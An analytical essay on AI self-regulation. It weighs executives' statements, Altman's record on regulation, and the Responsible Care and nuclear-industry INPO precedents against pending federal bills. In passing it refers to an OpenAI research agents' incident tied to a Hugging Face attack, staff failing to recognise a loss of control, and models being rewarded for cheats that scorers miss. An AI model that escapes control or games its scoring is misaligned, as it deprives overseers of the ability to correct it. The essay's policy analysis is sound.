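*Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of Huang's argument at Dreamforce. Huang said AI is hardware and software made by people, so safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. He said a company that lacks confidence in a product should not release it, and that market forces already push companies to behave this way. Otherwise, he said, companies should move as fast as they can.

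News coverage made Huang's views look less stable than they were. He seems to have consistently believed that control is normally achievable and that a company without it should stop. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts his earlier advice that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control with his statement to CBS, a few days after Dreamforce, that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. But *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he was still giving the earlier advice on 14 September. He also praised Coxon's "great courage" that day. Later that month, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026), he said that companies unable to control their systems should shut down.

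His view of the law has changed more. Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia chief urges laws, standards for safe AI* describes an earlier event in Stockholm where he called for new laws and engineering standards and said that legal norms for using AI "have to be developed".

Huang's rule of pausing when unsure is good practice, but a company can follow it exactly and still have an accident if its engineers are wrongly confident. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert about the agents' message board and advised that the test could go on. As far as anyone knows, they had no serious doubts.

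Engineering and law have also worked together before. Steam boilers exploded often in the United States in the late 19th century, and a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts responded with legal rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a detailed code that states and cities adopted as law. Engineers worked out how thick the steel should be, and inspectors enforced that standard even on manufacturers who preferred thinner steel.

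Huang has an obvious interest, because Nvidia sells most AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. He has accused others of a similar interest, suggesting that alarm about cybersecurity helps sell security products. Neither interest is evidence of who is right about the risk.

### Companies that are free to slow down

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still chairs a council that advises the president on science and technology, answered Amodei and Altman within about a day. Constantin reports that he told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

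Sacks was right that no law forces a company to train its next model, and OpenAI needed nobody's permission for its August pause. But his argument is incomplete because, judging by the models of AI races, one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on. He partly recognised this when he told the companies to agree among themselves. However, an agreement between competitors not to build a product might break competition law, and he called their request for a waiver an attempt to "form a cartel".

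His objection to an approval process, that federal approval could replace product liability, deserves more attention than it got. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of certain medical devices that federal regulators have approved. A company with an approved model might likewise escape lawsuits that would have made it more careful. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over a drug whose label the same regulator had approved. The statutes for devices and drugs differed, so Congress could write an AI law that requires approval and keeps liability.

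Sacks also doubted METR's independence. He called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a post quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), and warned that a framework designed by the companies would amount to regulatory capture. METR does have social ties to AI companies. But if those ties disqualify it, the obvious remedy is a government-appointed evaluator, which would bring Washington closer to the oversight Sacks opposes.

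### Laws that arrive too late

Altman's reason for going ahead without lawmakers was that they were taking too long. More than three years after his 2023 testimony, the federal framework he had expected did not exist. Meanwhile, OpenAI had gone from GPT-4, which could hold a conversation and pass exams, to models that settle famous problems in mathematics.

This is a strong reason for companies to act before a law exists, but a weak reason to leave the matter to them permanently. Legislators don't have to foresee each new model, because they can give an agency the power to demand information and stop dangerous work, as they did in aviation, and let it revise the technical rules.

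The industry is also partly responsible for the delay. In August 2025, the political group Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments to oppose candidates who favour stricter AI laws. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave in a personal capacity, but voters could fairly find it odd that OpenAI says Congress is too slow while its president funds opposition to such candidates.

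Altman has also cited the industry's record, telling Axios on 2 September that "it has all gone quite well so far" and that the industry had "risen to this challenge all along the way". If he meant that AI had not caused a catastrophe, he was right. But that record comes from weaker models, and METR thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because they could not do enough damage. Experience with those models is weak evidence of how companies would manage models that could.

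### What the critics object to

Some critics on both the left and the right question whether AI companies have the right to make decisions about AI, however competent the companies are. Martin reports that Sanders, a socialist, objected that "a handful of the richest people in the world" were making the choices about AI, and that Steve Bannon, a right-wing nationalist and former White House strategist to Trump, said people could not rely on tech oligarchs to regulate themselves. Altman conceded part of this at Davos in 2024, when he sympathised with people who ask why their future is in the companies' hands.

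Martin also lists Yoshua Bengio among those who say oversight cannot be left to the industry. Bengio's point that training rewards a model for any cheat the scoring program misses applies to companies too. When customers and courts miss a safety shortcut, the company that took it profits, and its rivals learn they can do the same.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that leaving the sector unregulated means "rolling dice with immense risks". His warning is useful because he knows the industry from inside and was arguing for limits on his own company. His motives are open to suspicion too, though, since Anthropic might gain from rules that it can meet more easily than smaller firms can.

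Outside monitoring may also need government backing. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison with banking by arguing that bank supervisors matter only because the "force of serious government penalty" backs them.

Anthropic's own proposal, the national testing law that Sarah Heck called for, would add some of that force. It would let the government block advanced models that "prove to be unsafe", as quoted by Berkowitz. The law would apply to every American developer, including those that never promised anything, and no company could withdraw from it.

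The proposal's effect would depend on two details that Heck's short statement did not settle. The first is who bears the burden of proof. "Prove to be unsafe" puts it on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the company. If the government had to prove a model unsafe and the tests were inconclusive, as tests of alignment often are, the company could go ahead. The second is whether the power covers models that are not for sale. A power to block sales would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not selling the research model.

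### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, and researchers have measured the results. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in other countries feared that the public would blame them all. The main US trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealing with local communities. Every member had to commit to the codes, but for more than a decade the association did not require independent certification and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

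Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether companies in the Responsible Care programme improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the federal inventory of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. Because larger factories emit more, they compared each factory's emissions with what one would expect from its size and line of business.

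The members improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to opportunism, because a company could benefit from the programme's good reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. Companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from joining, since they needed that reputation more.

A comparison like this can mislead if members differ from other companies in ways the data do not show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that in a 2013 study of roughly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

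The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents, estimating that Responsible Care cut them by about 69% at members' plants. The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation may therefore work quite well where a company's failures harm the company itself, and badly where they harm outsiders.

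If AI follows the same pattern, companies will get better at preventing agents from deleting customers' files or leaking the companies' own secrets. They will do less to prevent harm to strangers and unlikely disasters that would harm the world far more than the companies themselves. The White House accord is somewhat stronger than the early version of Responsible Care because it provides for outside audits, but, like that version, it has no penalties.

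### The nuclear operators' institute

The most favourable example of self-policing comes from nuclear power. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years, watch operators at work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them at a yearly meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so executives whose plants are badly run are embarrassed in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

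Safety improved greatly. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible to almost 90%, so safety and profit rose together. Not all of the improvement can be attributed to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

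Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere, which gave each of them a reason to care how the others behaved. The law adds a financial reason. If an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, if necessary more than $150 million per reactor. These contributions also make it more likely that victims will be paid even if the company responsible runs out of money.

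The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised its management for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the utility's leaders bluntly that they had failed, and the top executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the threat of action by the NRC.

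| What helped INPO | Do frontier AI companies have it? |
|---|---|
| A small number of members | Yes |
| An accident at one member hurts them all | Partly: the Hugging Face breach brought scrutiny of the whole industry, but rivals can also win the customers of a company in trouble |
| Members did not compete for customers, because most utilities had regional monopolies | No |
| Members knew what a well-run plant looked like | Only for basic security and monitoring |
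| A poor grade raised the cost of insurance | No known equivalent |
| A regulator could shut a member down | Not in the United States; in the EU, the Commission can withdraw models from the market |

Competition is probably the hardest difference to overcome. A utility lost nothing by telling another how it had prevented a fault, whereas an AI company may give away a commercial advantage. Amodei suggested the right attitude at Dreamforce. *"We don’t need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described a carmaker hearing about a rival's safety incident, perhaps with its brakes, and said "let's look at our own record". An AI version of INPO could make that routine by having engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic inspect each other's companies. They would learn each other's secrets, though, so the companies might insist on inspectors from elsewhere.

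Governments can supply the regulator more easily. They could keep self-regulation too, since INPO still does much of the detailed work that the NRC would struggle to do alone.

### Altman's record on regulation

Altman once asked for a regulator with more power over AI than the ones the United States is now considering. On 16 May 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects below the threshold.

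Two years later, on 8 May 2025, he opposed much the same idea, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He still thought some policy was good, but said he had become more afraid of it going too far. By then, OpenAI had also opposed California's SB 1047 and asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws.

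| Date | Position of Altman or OpenAI | Who would have the final say on a powerful model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | License the most capable systems | A federal agency |
| 2024 | Opposed California's SB 1047 | The company |
| May 2025 | No approval before release, light federal rules | The company |
| February 2026 | The world "urgently" needs regulation | Not specified |
| June 2026 | An international body that could make a slowdown possible | Not fully specified |
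| September 2026 | Trust the companies, and pass "mandatory, capability-based" federal requirements | Not fully specified |

Altman's critics say he calls for regulation until it is about to pass. The record partly supports them. He asked for licensing when Congress had no bill close to passing, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which had a real chance of becoming law. But the company supported California's auditing laws in 2026 and asked for a stronger SB 53, so the pattern has exceptions.

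Circumstances had also changed between the two hearings. By May 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could build models close to America's best. Senators who had asked Altman in 2023 how to prevent harm now mostly asked how to beat China. Altman may have sincerely changed his mind in those two years, or he may have found the new position convenient.

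The breach at Hugging Face then pushed him back towards binding rules, though apparently not as far as a licence that the government could revoke. Deccan Chronicle reported that at Dreamforce he was "very confident" that the industry could develop AI safely. If he meant that companies should behave well while Congress writes the rules, his remark is compatible with OpenAI's request for mandatory requirements. It is much harder to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, in which he asked for an agency that could overrule a confident company.

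### What Washington had done by December

The threat of regulation that made INPO effective was weak in Washington. On 14 September, Trump telephoned Huang, who put him on speaker on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, in Scribner's account. "The whole thing is a hoax." The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump also called efforts to slow AI politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. Companies that hear this from the president have less reason to fear that the government will regulate them if they fail to police themselves.

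Trump's government had done more than his words suggest. In June he signed an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security, and the White House set up a clearinghouse for security flaws involving frontier models, according to Wallstreetcn. Neither these measures nor the accord of 29 September, which came two weeks after the phone call, gave a federal agency the power to stop a model.

Congress had no shortage of proposals. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported on the day of Trump's call. The main ones that bear on self-regulation, apart from Sanders and Casar's ban, were these:

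- *The AI Kill Switch Act* would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to restrict, pause or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system showed signs of going out of control in a way that threatened catastrophe. Wallstreetcn describes it as a bill from both parties.

- *A Senate draft* would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

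- *A House draft* by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to the role the NRC played at Peach Bottom. Unlike a power over releases, it could in principle cover a model that a company uses only for research. It would still need officials who can recognise a loss of control in time, which even OpenAI's own staff failed to do in July. The Senate draft would answer Sacks's worry by combining liability with a power to block.

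*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on the day Altman spoke, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

The proposals to override state laws could remove most of the binding American rules on frontier AI, which came from California and New York. California was also the government suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. If Congress replaced the state rules with a federal regulator that could shut down dangerous work, self-regulation would gain the backing that INPO had. If it overrode them without creating such a regulator, American companies would be policing themselves with fewer outsiders able to step in than when Altman asked for trust.
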